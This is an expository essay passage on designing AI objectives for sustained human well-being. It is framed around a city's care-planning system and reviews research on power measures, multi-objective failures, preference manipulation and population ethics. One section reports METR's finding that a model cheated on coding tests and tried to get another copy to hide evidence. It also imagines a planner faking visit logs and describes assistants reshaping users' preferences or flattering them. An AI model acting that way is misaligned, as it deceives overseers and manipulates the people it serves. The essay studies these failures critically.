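Heitzig and Potham cite this problem in explaining why their robot doesn't always choose the highest-scoring action. It chooses each action $a$ with a probability proportional to

$$2^{\beta_r Q(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the action's score in bits and $\beta_r$ is the degree of maximisation. With $\beta_r = 1$, an action that scores one bit more than another is twice as likely. With $\beta_r = 5$, it is 32 times as likely. A low value means that the robot will more often take actions that reduce people's power even by its own measure. A high value makes it more likely to take actions that only appear to increase their power, because its world model is wrong or because the measure leaves something out.

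The right value of $\beta_r$ depends on how many plans are available. Suppose one plan is good and 1,000 others each score 5 bits less. The robot chooses the good plan 3% of the time when $\beta_r$ is 1, 51% when it is 2, and 97% when it is 3. But if a mistake in the world model makes one harmful plan look 5 bits better than 1,000 good ones, a robot with $\beta_r = 3$ chooses the harmful plan 97% of the time. Soft maximisation therefore protects people from small errors in the score much better than from large ones.

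Choosing softly also can't replace a constraint, because every available action keeps some chance of being chosen. The city could combine the two by removing all plans that breach the floor and letting the planner choose softly among the rest.

Heitzig and Potham warn that a rule against any fall in long-term human power may be impossible to keep. When a resident breaks her hip, for example, she loses options under any plan, so the planner may have no way to keep the total from falling. The city could instead require that nobody have less power than they would have had without the planner. The planner can always meet this requirement if it has the option of doing nothing, but the requirement guarantees Tom no more power than he would have had anyway.

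### Language models with several targets

Engineers increasingly give AI systems their aims in words. A language model might manage the visits from a description of what each resident needs, without any training on those needs. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could follow such aims over a long series of decisions. Each model completed ten trials of each task, with 100 decisions per trial. At every step it received the rules, its past actions and their results, with a separate score for each aim.

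In one task, two models each had to keep a single quantity close to a target while random changes pushed it up and down. Both mostly succeeded. In another task, they had to do the same for two independent quantities, each with a target of 100. If a quantity was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost 10 points for each unit of the gap. It gained 1 point for each unit it added.

In some trials, the models began sensibly and then kept increasing one of the two quantities. The most extreme example that Pihlakas and Kuriakose present comes from GPT-4o mini. From step 31 it added 15 units to the second quantity, then 20, then 25, and kept raising the amount with few interruptions. The second quantity ended 10,978 units above the target, while the first was only 3 units above. Near the end the model was adding 325 units at a time, which earned 325 points and brought a penalty of almost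 110,000.

A third task rewarded the models for building up two totals evenly. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first total from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 and 154. A reminder to balance the totals improved the results but didn't prevent such failures.

These failures differ from the ones in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model because the objective left nothing out and the models' actions lowered their own scores. Pihlakas and Kuriakose hypothesise that a model may start copying the pattern of its own recent actions, or that training on weighted sums may encourage it to concentrate on one aim. They don't report how often each failure occurred, because they wanted to show what kinds of failure were possible.

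Both models were small, and newer or larger ones may do better. In a related test, several copies of a model shared a stock of fish for up to twelve months. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini exhausted the stock within a month or two, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 made it last the whole year.

Of these experiments, BioBlue comes closest to testing constraints on well-being, since its targets resemble bodily needs, but it involved no actual person's needs. It also tested penalties described to the model, not constraints enforced by something else. A few lines of code that rejected any addition to a quantity already above its range would have prevented GPT-4o mini's runaway trial. The city could check the planner's schedules the same way. This would work well for the two-day rule, which a program can test, but less well for a requirement that Tom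 have good company.

### Breaking the rules of a test

A check of this kind depends on the records available to the program, and a capable system may satisfy it without doing what its designers wanted. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an article in the AI publication Transformer.

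METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In its trial submissions for one task, it hid code that revealed information about the secret tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores such attempts.

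| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and it notes that the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

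The test concerns software, but the city would face a similar choice when scoring its planner. Suppose the planner keeps the log of visits and learns that it can record a phone call to Tom as a visit. If the city counts every logged visit as a success, the planner seems to keep the two-day rule perfectly. If inspectors find the false entries and count them as failures, its score falls. But training on that score would discourage only the false entries that the inspectors found, and could teach the planner to make false entries that are harder to detect.

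METR has the same concern about future models. It was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. The incidents that OpenAI reported already included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. For the two-day rule, at least, the city can get evidence from outside the planner's records by asking Tom whether anyone came, as long as the planner neither chooses when to call him nor writes down his answer.

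## What "for all" requires

Even if the planner keeps honest records, the city has a limited number of carers, so an hour with Tom is an hour that somebody else doesn't get. An objective that covers everyone has to specify how one person's gain compares with another's loss. An assistant that serves only one person doesn't face this problem, but its help may leave the people around her worse off.

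### When helping one person costs another

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms, so the rest of the team can't find one. Yang and colleagues tested the general problem on five-by-five grids, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal square, and a new goal appears when they reach it. The assistant can move the boxes that block the way.

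The researchers trained the assistant with two different rewards. One was the user's empowerment, meaning how much her moves influence where she is three steps later. The other was for helping her reach her goal. Neither reward included anything about the bystander. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table shows how often the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant, over 100 random maps for each set of abilities.

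| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the map | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The definition of disempowerment counts a loss of any size, so an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander might score near 50%. Most of these figures are therefore weak evidence of harm, though the 96% is much harder to explain by chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and learns to stop them. The assistant trained on empowerment already models the bystander as moving at random, so it gains less from immobilizing anyone.

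Some bystanders lost out because the assistant did nothing to help them. In one map, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. The user's goals never appeared in that corner, so the assistant left the box in place. Tom is in a similar position if Vera's assistant has no reason to think about him.

As a remedy, the researchers trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 more maps. In 106 of these, an assistant working only for the user had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward for reaching her goals. The sum gave both people equal weight, though Yang and colleagues say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

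### Three ways to combine people's power

A sum doesn't distinguish between an extra bit of power for someone who has many options and an extra bit for someone who has almost none. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power differently:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

Here $I_h$ is the power of person $h$ in bits, and $\xi$ (xi) is a positive number that sets how strongly the score favours people with little power. With $\xi = 1$, a person who can be sure of attaining any one of $k$ goals adds $1/k$ to the sum, and a smaller sum gives a higher score. If Vera has 3 bits (eight goals) and Tom has 1 bit (two goals), the sum is $1/8 + 1/2 = 5/8$, and $P$ is 0.68. If they have the same total of 4 bits but split it equally, the sum is $1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2$, and $P$ is 1.

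A designer could also give absolute priority to whoever has least. The three rules can each choose a different plan:

| | Vera | Tom | Total | Lowest | $P$ with $\xi = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 6 bits | 1 bit | **7** | 1 | 0.96 |
| Plan B | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 | **2** | 1.00 |
| Plan C | 5 bits | 1.9 bits | 6.9 | 1.9 | **1.74** |

Compared with plan B, plan C gives Tom a tenth of a bit less and Vera three bits more. Absolute priority rules out this exchange, while $P$ allows it. But the result depends on $\xi$. When $\xi$ is below about 0.04, $P$ ranks plan A first, as the total does, and when $\xi$ is above about 10, $P$ ranks plan B first.

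Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from nine axioms. Under the first four, the score depends only on each person's power, stays the same if people trade levels of power, rises whenever anyone gains power, and compares two situations without regard to people whose power is the same in both. The fifth requires that adding a person with unlimited power leave the score unchanged, because the score is meant to focus on people who lack power. Together, these five axioms imply that the score converts each person's power into a number, adds the numbers, and rescales the total.

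The sixth axiom, delay invariance, carries over from the measure of individual power. It requires that scaling everybody's capabilities down by the same factor not change how situations compare. This leaves three possibilities: an extra bit can count for more as a person's power grows, count the same for everyone, or count for less as a person's power grows. To select the third, Heitzig and Potham add either of two further axioms. One requires the score to rise when power passes from a more powerful person to a less powerful one without reversing their positions. The other requires that some losses be so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them. The last axiom, which concerns a single person with power in two unrelated areas of life, fixes the logarithm.

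The fifth axiom seems to matter more here than its place in the list suggests. Under either of the first two possibilities, a person with unlimited power would add an unlimited amount to the score, which that axiom forbids. So anyone who accepts the first six axioms is already committed to favouring people with less power. A defender of the plain sum can reject the fifth axiom, since it isn't obvious why someone's arrival should count for nothing just because she has a great deal of power.

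The formula usually leads to equal shares. A planner dividing a budget between two people who turn money into power in the same way will normally split it evenly. It will concentrate the money on one of them only if power rises very steeply with money. This could happen if both need a wheelchair and the budget covers only one, since half the price of a wheelchair may not get either of them out of the house.

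### How safe a person's last choice is

Someone with 1 bit of power can still choose between two things, such as staying in and going out. Heitzig and Potham prove that if the planner takes this last choice from one person, no gain to $k$ others who also start with 1 bit can make up for it, provided that

$$k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$$

Before the change, each of the $k + 1$ people adds $2^{-\xi}$ to the sum, so the sum is at most 1. Afterwards, the person without a choice adds 1 and the others still add a positive amount, so the sum is larger and the score is lower.

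In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham choose $\xi = 1$ because it protects a person's last choice against gains to any one other person. It doesn't protect that choice against gains to two people. Suppose Elsie, Vera and Arthur have two options each. The planner prefers a lower sum of the reciprocals of these numbers, which is now $0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5$. If the planner leaves Elsie with one option and gives Vera and Arthur five each, the sum falls to $1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4$, so it prefers to take away Elsie's choice.

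Elsie is safer if the others already have plenty of options, since extra ones then count for little. With $\xi = 1$, no gain to 512 people with 1,024 options each could justify taking her last choice. But to protect her against gains to eight billion people who have only two options each, the designer would need a $\xi$ of about 33.

But with $\xi$ as high as 33, the planner would raise one person's power from 1 bit to 1.1 even if that cut more than seven billion other people from 1,024 options each to four. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the inequality aversion in their result may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to the idea of minimal individual rights. At $\xi = 1$, though, the protection looks too weak for a right, because two other people's gains can override it. The city could protect Elsie's last choice more directly by making it a constraint and using a moderate $\xi$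 for everything else.

### Who is on the list

Heitzig and Potham's model has a fixed set of people. They expect large-scale uses to raise questions about who counts as human, as well as problems from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people.

The formula already shows one such problem. If Vera and Tom have 2 bits each, $P$ is 1. If Arthur moves to the city, also with 2 bits, the sum rises from $1/2$ to $3/4$ and $P$ falls to 0.42, although nobody has lost anything. This follows from the axiom about unlimited power. If only someone with unlimited power can join without changing the score, anyone with less must lower it.

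The people who most need help lower the score most. If Arthur had arrived with 0 bits, $P$ would have fallen to −0.58. A planner that could influence who counted as a resident would get the highest score by leaving out people like him. A death could also raise the score. When Arthur has 2 bits, $P$ is 0.42. If he then died and stayed in the sum with 0 bits, $P$ would fall to −0.58, but if the software removed him, $P$ would rise to 1.

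A fixed list removes these incentives, but it leaves out a child born next year. The city could instead divide the sum by the number of people before taking the logarithm. The score would then stay at 2 when Arthur arrives with 2 bits. But the planner could still raise this average by getting people with little power removed from the list. Whichever formula the city chooses, it needs to prevent the planner from deciding who is on the list.

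### Principles that cannot all hold

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) draws on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius to argue that no formula for ranking populations will avoid every problem of this kind. An objective that maximises total well-being will rank a huge population whose lives are barely worth living above a smaller one whose lives are excellent, a result known as the repugnant conclusion. An objective that maximises average well-being can rank adding a tortured person above adding many happy ones. If 1,000 people have a well-being of 100, adding 1,000 people at 90 lowers the average to 95, while adding one person at −500 lowers it only to 99.4.

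The simplest theorem that Eckersley presents uses four principles, each of which sounds reasonable. Suppose 1,000 people have excellent lives, at level 100.

1. **Dominance addition.** Adding people whose lives are worth living, while making everyone else better off, doesn't make things worse. So 1,000 people at 101 together with a million at 1 are at least as good as the original population.
2. **Inequality aversion.** If enough people are badly off, an equal population of the same size, a little above their level, is at least as good. Suppose a million is enough. Then 1,001,000 people at 2 are at least as good as the unequal population.
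3. **Egalitarian dominance.** If everyone in an equal population is better off than everyone in another of the same size, the first is better. So 1,001,000 people at 3 are better than the same number at 2.
4. **Quality.** Some equal population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living. If the original population is one of these, it is at least as good as 1,001,000 people at 3.

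The first three comparisons imply that the last population is better than the original, but the fourth implies that it is not. An objective that ranks all populations consistently must therefore violate at least one of the principles. Adding up well-being violates the fourth. If bits of power stand in for well-being, Heitzig and Potham's score violates the first, because adding people lowers the score.

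The city could reply that its planner never decides how many people exist. Eckersley thinks systems that allocate medical resources already decide this indirectly, since they affect how long people live and whether they can have children. He considers it irresponsible to build in a choice between the principles while people disagree so much about them.

He also does not think a system can avoid the conflict by learning its objective from people. When people compare outcomes two at a time, their answers reflect the same incompatible principles. The system would also learn only from people who exist now, so it may neglect those who come later.

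Feedback from several people can conflict even when each of them is consistent. Suppose three residents rank uses for a spare hour of care:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | Outings | Meals | Repairs |
| Tom | Meals | Repairs | Outings |
| Arthur | Repairs | Outings | Meals |

Two of the three prefer outings to meals, two prefer meals to repairs, and two prefer repairs to outings. A reward model that gives each option a single score must go against at least one of these majorities, or score the options equally and reflect none of them. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that other ways of combining rankings also run into difficulty. Eckersley suggests that some of the theorem's assumptions may not apply to AI, including that different people's preferences can't be compared. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are more doubtful about combining everyone's preferences into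 one target. They note that even one person's preferences may be incomplete, and that no developer with a realistic chance of building an impartial planner for humanity has an incentive to do so.

### Leaving some comparisons undecided

Eckersley's own solution is to give AI systems uncertain objectives. One version lets the system treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable. In the four-step example, the system must leave more than one comparison undecided, because the other three would settle a single undecided one. He proves that the system must be uncertain about at least two of the conflicting principles.

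In another version, the system assigns a probability to each comparison. Any consistent ranking gets at least one of the four comparisons wrong, so their chances of being wrong must add up to at least 100%, and at least one must have a chance of 25% or more. With $n$ comparisons, that minimum is $1/n$. Eckersley suggests that a system could take the action with the highest probability of being best if that probability exceeds the next highest by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision.

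He also hopes that uncertainty would make powerful systems safer. He conjectures, without proof, that a system certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, and that an uncertain one will leave them alone unless they threaten a wide range of objectives.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) takes up Eckersley's argument and adds another impossibility theorem, with five conditions. More recent papers deal with what a system should do when its objective leaves a choice open. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that the system must still choose one action. It can use hidden weights, which brings back the ranking it was supposed to avoid. It can choose arbitrarily, which the paper regards as giving up on alignment with human values. Or it can ask people, who don't have time to answer every question. Eckersley also lists random choice and human supervision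 among the possible responses, and accepts that none is ideal.

Choosing at random may be less of a failure when the options benefit different people. If Tom and Elsie have equally strong claims to an hour of care that the planner can't divide, a coin toss gives each of them a fair chance. But the planner first has to recognise that their claims are close enough to justify a coin toss, and Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that current methods can't do this.

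Wang discusses a simulation of liver transplants in the United States. Sending livers farther gives the sickest patients a better chance wherever they live, but the organs spend longer in transit. The researchers compared hundreds of allocation rules and recorded total deaths, regional differences and transport distance, among other results. A computer could discard any rule that was worse than another on at least one measure and better on none. The researchers left the choice among the remaining rules to policymakers.

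This method can't distinguish hard choices from easy ones. A rule that shortened the average journey by a kilometre and caused a hundred more deaths could stay on the list, because it does better on one measure. The method also treats two equally good rules the same as two that people can't compare. If the planner asked the city about every such pair, it would ask about many choices that nobody finds difficult.

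*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) traces part of the problem to how developers collect feedback. Raters usually have to say which of two answers is better, even if they find them incomparable. Someone forced to choose may choose differently the next time, and a system that learns from her will model her as irrational. In an assistance game, this can give the system less reason to defer to her. A councillor who can't decide between Tom's hour and Elsie's, and answers differently on Monday and Thursday, could therefore lose influence over the planner. If she could answer "I can't compare these", the planner would learn that the choice is hard rather than infer that her judgement is poor.

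## What "sustained" requires when people change

A councillor who can't decide between Tom's hour and Elsie's this week may have a firm view in ten years, and by then the city will have different residents with different needs. An objective that sustains the conditions of well-being therefore has to make them last, so the planner must not wear out the carers needed for next year's visits. It also has to ensure that the conditions still suit people as their values change, sometimes because of the planner itself.

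### Adding up power over time

Heitzig and Potham deal with the first demand by extending their score for present human power, $P$, into the future. For one possible course of events they calculate

$$T = -\log_2 \sum_{u \ge 0} \gamma^{u}\, 2^{-\eta P_u}$$

Here $P_u$ is the value of $P$ after $u$ steps, $\gamma$ is the robot's discount factor, and $\eta$ (eta) is a positive number. As with $P$, a smaller sum gives a higher score.

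The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much weight later steps get. One axiom behind the formula requires the score to rise when power comes earlier, so $\gamma$ must be below 1. With a yearly factor of 0.99, a year a century away has a weight of 0.37, and a year five centuries away has a weight of 0.007. The weights also depend on the length of a step. If a designer kept the factor at 0.99 but switched from yearly to daily steps, a day one year from now would have a weight of only 0.026.

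The parameter $\eta$ sets how strongly the robot prefers an even path. Suppose $\eta$ is 1 and two years count equally. If $P$ is 2 bits in both years, the sum is $1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5$ and $T$ is 1. If $P$ is 4 bits in one year and 0 in the other, the sum is $1/16 + 1 = 1.06$ and $T$ is about −0.09, even though total power is the same. The axioms also allow formulas that are neutral about unevenness or favour it. Heitzig and Potham choose their formula because they want the robot to reduce inequality between times.

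This preference offsets some of the discounting. Suppose 1,000 residents each have 1,024 options, and the planner can prevent a single year, five centuries away, in which nobody has any choice, by halving everyone's options this year. With $\xi$ and $\eta$ both at 1, the distant year would add about 6.6 to the sum and the halving would add about 1, so the planner would accept the halving. If the planner added up discounted bits instead, the distant year would subtract less than a tenth of a bit and the halving would subtract a whole bit, so the planner would let the distant year happen.

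The planner also has to compare plans whose results are uncertain. For this, the long-term score is

$$L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[2^{-\rho T}\right]$$

where $\rho$ (rho) sets the aversion to uncertainty. Suppose one plan gives a $T$ of 1 for sure and another gives 3 or 0 with equal chances. The second has the higher average, but with $\rho = 1$ the planner chooses the first, because the bad outcome counts for more. It would take the gamble if $\rho$ were below about 0.69. Setting $\rho$ to 1 also lets engineers calculate the score one step at a time, but that convenience is no reason to think it is the right attitude to risk.

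### A delay that affects everything

Heitzig and Potham point out that a delay common to all plans doesn't change how the robot chooses. Suppose a flood makes everything take a year longer, whichever of two plans the robot picks. Everyone's capability for every goal then falls by the same factor. The scores are logarithms, so both plans lose the same number of bits. Soft maximisation depends only on the difference between scores, so if the robot was 32 times as likely to choose one plan as the other, it still is.

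They add that this discourages the robot from disempowering people even in the far future. That seems too strong, because people usually keep their power for many years before a distant loss. Suppose a plan would permanently halve everyone's options, and the alternative would change nothing. With a yearly discount factor of 0.99, a degree of maximisation of 5, and $\xi$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ all at 1, the robot's choice depends on when the loss begins.

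| When the loss begins | How many times likelier the robot is to choose the harmless plan |
|---|---|
| Now | 32 |
| In a century | 4.8 |
| In five centuries | 1.03 |

The years before the loss are the same under both plans, and they make up most of each sum. A robot with these settings would give almost no weight to a permanent loss starting five centuries from now.

The order in which a designer combines people and times also matters. Heitzig and Potham first combine everyone's power at each moment and then combine the moments. The score is therefore the same whether Tom is worst off every year or the residents take turns being worst off. In an appendix they describe the opposite order, which first scores each person's whole life. With $\rho = 1$, that order favours taking turns if $\xi$ is above 1. At $\xi = 1$, the value they chose in their 2025 paper, it also gives both cases the same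 score.

### Conditions that can last for ever

The same appendix suggests using long-term power as a constraint while the robot assists someone. The robot could take an action only if the expected future scored at least as high as keeping $P$ at today's level forever. But this rule lets early gains offset a later collapse. With the settings above, it would permit a plan that doubled everyone's options for five centuries and then permanently cut them to a sixty-fourth of today's number.

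Viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed, avoids this exchange. It starts from a set of acceptable states, $K$, and identifies the states from which some policy can stay within $K$ for ever. These states form the viability kernel:

$$\{\,x_0 : \text{some policy keeps } x_t \in K \text{ for all } t \ge 0\,\}$$

Suppose a village heats its homes with wood from its own woodland and needs 10 tonnes each winter. Whatever the villagers leave standing grows by 5% before the next winter. If they start with 210 tonnes, they burn 10, leave 200, and have 210 again a year later. If they start with 200, they have 199.5 the next year and less each year after that. They stay warm for 62 winters and run short in the 63rd.

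The kernel contains every state with at least 210 tonnes. A planner could apply it by always leaving 200 tonnes standing. Villagers with 250 tonnes could burn 50 at once without breaking this rule. The rule needs no discount factor, whereas a yearly factor of 0.99 would give the 63rd winter only about half the weight of the first.

The kernel doesn't help villagers who start outside it choose a plan. With 200 tonnes, they could burn 9.5 tonnes every winter for ever, or 10 tonnes for 62 winters, but neither plan meets the requirement permanently. Risk can also make a permanent requirement impossible to meet. If fire has a 1% chance of destroying the woodland each year, the woodland has a 0.37 chance of surviving a century and zero chance of surviving for ever. A designer then has to settle for a limited period and an accepted level of risk, as the city did with Tom's meals.

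The villagers also have to decide whether 10 tonnes is the right requirement. Their grandchildren might insulate the houses and need less, or want warmer rooms and need more, so the planner could keep exactly 10 tonnes available for ever and still fail them.

### When a system shapes the views that judge it

An AI system that people use for years may change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

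In their model, a person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, determines how she scores each event. The system's actions can change that state. Different policies may score best under different states, so a designer who wants the best policy has to decide which state's scores count.

Two cases show why this is hard. Bob does not want to see conspiracy videos, but if the system shows him some, he will become a conspiracy theorist who wants more. The first video scores −100 by his original views, and each later one scores 100 by his new ones. Derek, in a case adapted from Parfit, wants above all to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike being a poet. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each.

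| Objective | Whose views count | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's views at each moment | Converting Bob pays, because later scores make up for the first |
| Final reward | The views she holds at the end | Any influence pays if it leaves her satisfied |
| Initial reward | The views she holds at the start | It can lock those views in, or push Derek into a life he dislikes |
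| Natural shifts | The views she would have developed without the system | It gives up on helping her improve on those views, and can still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her views at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | Often the only permitted policy is to do nothing |
| Myopic reward | Her views about the next step only | Some influence pays at once, and the system is less capable |
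| Privileged reward | One set of views that designers consider correct | Designers must choose the views, and the system can still lead her away from them |
| ParetoUD | Every set of views she could come to hold must rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing passes |

Carroll and colleagues think several existing methods resemble the first three objectives. Recommender systems that learn from clicks resemble the first. Training chatbots on ratings that people give after reading an answer resembles the second, which may help explain why chatbots flatter people. Learning someone's preferences once and then optimising for them over a long period resembles the third.

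Shortening the period over which a system plans does not remove the problem. Converting Bob increases reward only from the third step, so a system that planned two steps ahead would not convert him. But clickbait raises a user's engagement at once and reduces her trust in the system later, so a system with a short planning period would use it, while one that planned further ahead might not. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases, that a system maximising real-time reward will change a person's views if it plans far enough ahead and the change raises her average score. A designer who lengthens the planning period to make good conditions last can therefore give the system more reason to change people.

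Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is the most cautious of the eight. It allows a policy only if the policy is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of views the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that no other passing policy improves on by some of those views without being worse by others. For Bob, only doing nothing passes, because showing him the videos is worse than doing nothing by his original views.

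Several of these objectives also need a definition of doing nothing, which Carroll and colleagues admit can be hard to supply. A care planner that sends nobody to Tom still affects him, since years alone may make him stop wanting company. The city could use his life before the planner as the baseline, but that would treat as natural whatever he had already learned to accept.

### Growth and manipulation

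In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that designers should expect AI systems to influence what people want and should govern that influence. They treat alignment as control over the path a person's preferences follow. In their account, preferences have layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values, and all the layers can change as people act.

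In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, a change to the news feed shifted the emotions users expressed. In another study, people who left Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less polarised and reported greater well-being. These studies show that a platform can affect people on a large scale. They are weaker evidence that it can change lasting values, which are harder to shift than a mood.

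Kanwal and Tran propose five constraints on a system's influence:

- **Inner coherence.** The system may cause only limited conflict between the layers of a person's preferences.
- **Reflective endorsement.** When she looks back at the end of the period, she must not wish too strongly that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence.** There is a limit on how far and how fast her preferences may move from a baseline. For a teaching system, the baseline might be the effect of a human tutor.
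- **Epistemic integrity.** On average, the system must not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Bob's conversion would satisfy some of these. He is glad of it afterwards, and if he reorganises his life around the conspiracy, his wants and values may agree perfectly. A limit on speed would prevent a sudden conversion, though perhaps not a gradual one. Epistemic integrity rules out both if the videos are false. A designer can apply it without a theory of the good, but it does require a standard of evidence, which is why Kanwal and Tran restrict it to factual error.

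Cases without false beliefs are harder. Suppose Elsie tries the chess club for a month and comes to love it, while Arthur's assistant keeps suggesting television until he loses interest in his pigeons. Neither has acquired a false belief, their preferences have changed equally, and both are happy with the result. The first four constraints can't distinguish the two cases, but many people would say Elsie has grown and Arthur has been diminished.

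The nun gave up many interests when she entered her order, and she would call that growth, so it may not be enough to say that Elsie gained an interest and Arthur lost one. Heitzig and Potham's measure suggests another test, because their robot could gain by making people better at carrying out their own choices. Teaching Elsie to use the bus would count in the robot's favour, whatever she did with the skill. But this test covers only growth in competence, and a person can become better at getting what she wants while coming to want worse things.

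A more promising test is how the change happened. Elsie knew about the trial, agreed to it and could have left, whereas Arthur didn't know that his assistant was steering him. A city could forbid hidden influence without deciding whether pigeons are better than television. But this test doesn't settle every case either. Children can't give informed consent to their education, and someone with an addiction may refuse help that she would later be grateful for.

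Kanwal and Tran accept that a system may need to intervene where a person's existing path includes addiction or discrimination. They say that alignment remains underdetermined until designers commit to a view of which changes count as improvements. Within their constraints, the system also maximises the person's true well-being, including objective aspects of flourishing. Their proposal therefore limits how a system may pursue well-being but still relies on an account of what well-being is.

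Carroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their model. They note that the influence can seem welcome under a different story about the same states and scores. If Bob disliked opera at first and the system taught him to love it, the numbers could be identical to those in the conspiracy case. A designer who has only the numbers cannot tell which story is true. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a theory that settles such cases.

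### Who may revise the requirement

If designers can't fully specify which changes are good, the people affected need a way to correct those changes. In the earlier example of a city that scores contentment, a residents' council could replace the measure every spring. But Carroll and colleagues warn that periodic retraining may not undo lock-in, because a person whose views the system has shaped may ask it to continue. The council could renew the measure every year because the planner had taught its members to like it.

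The philosopher Will MacAskill takes up the problem for society as a whole. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he proposes aiming for "viatopia", a society that may not know its destination but has the resources, wisdom and flexibility to steer towards a good one. He rejects both a narrow ideal and a policy of fixing problems one at a time. The research organisation's provisional list of conditions for viatopia includes very low catastrophic risk, a wide range of possible futures, public discussion in which better arguments win over time, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

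That last condition fixes something permanently, or almost permanently. MacAskill compares it to the United States Constitutional Convention, according to a summary of an interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*. The delegates locked in a way of making decisions that left room for experiment. But they also barred any amendment that would let Congress ban the import of slaves before 1808, and the people this harmed most had no vote. A procedure can entrench an injustice if some of the people it affects have no part in designing it.

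A commenter on Forethought's newsletter objected that if people were capable of a productive discussion about where to go, they would already have had one, so expecting a useful consensus is itself utopian. MacAskill can answer that viatopia needs agreement about how to decide, which is easier to reach than agreement about the destination. But it still needs a good deal of agreement, including from people who would rather not expose their way of life to open debate.

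Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives further reasons to doubt that people will come to agree. People with different values now support health, wealth and autonomy because these help with almost any aim. That agreement may break down once technology supplies such goods in abundance and lets people pursue more specific aims. For example, a life arranged for maximum pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss with few desires left, which would look very different from a life arranged to satisfy desires. The essay also compares moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

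If this is right, a floor that nearly everyone accepts today may become controversial as AI improves, which is a reason to keep it open to revision. But *Convergence and Compromise* also points out that much past moral progress came from groups who campaigned for themselves. Chickens can't campaign, Elsie and residents who are not yet born won't, and developers could design digital minds that never complain. If the floor is revised only when someone complains, the revisions will overlook all of these groups.

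Control over AI is also far from widely shared. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, MacAskill says that society is handing more and more decisions to AI systems that have a lot of discretion, and that a few AI companies currently decide the nature of that discretion. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, adds that only a few people within those companies may make that decision. The care planner's supplier could hold similar power over the city if its engineers were the only people able to change the objective.

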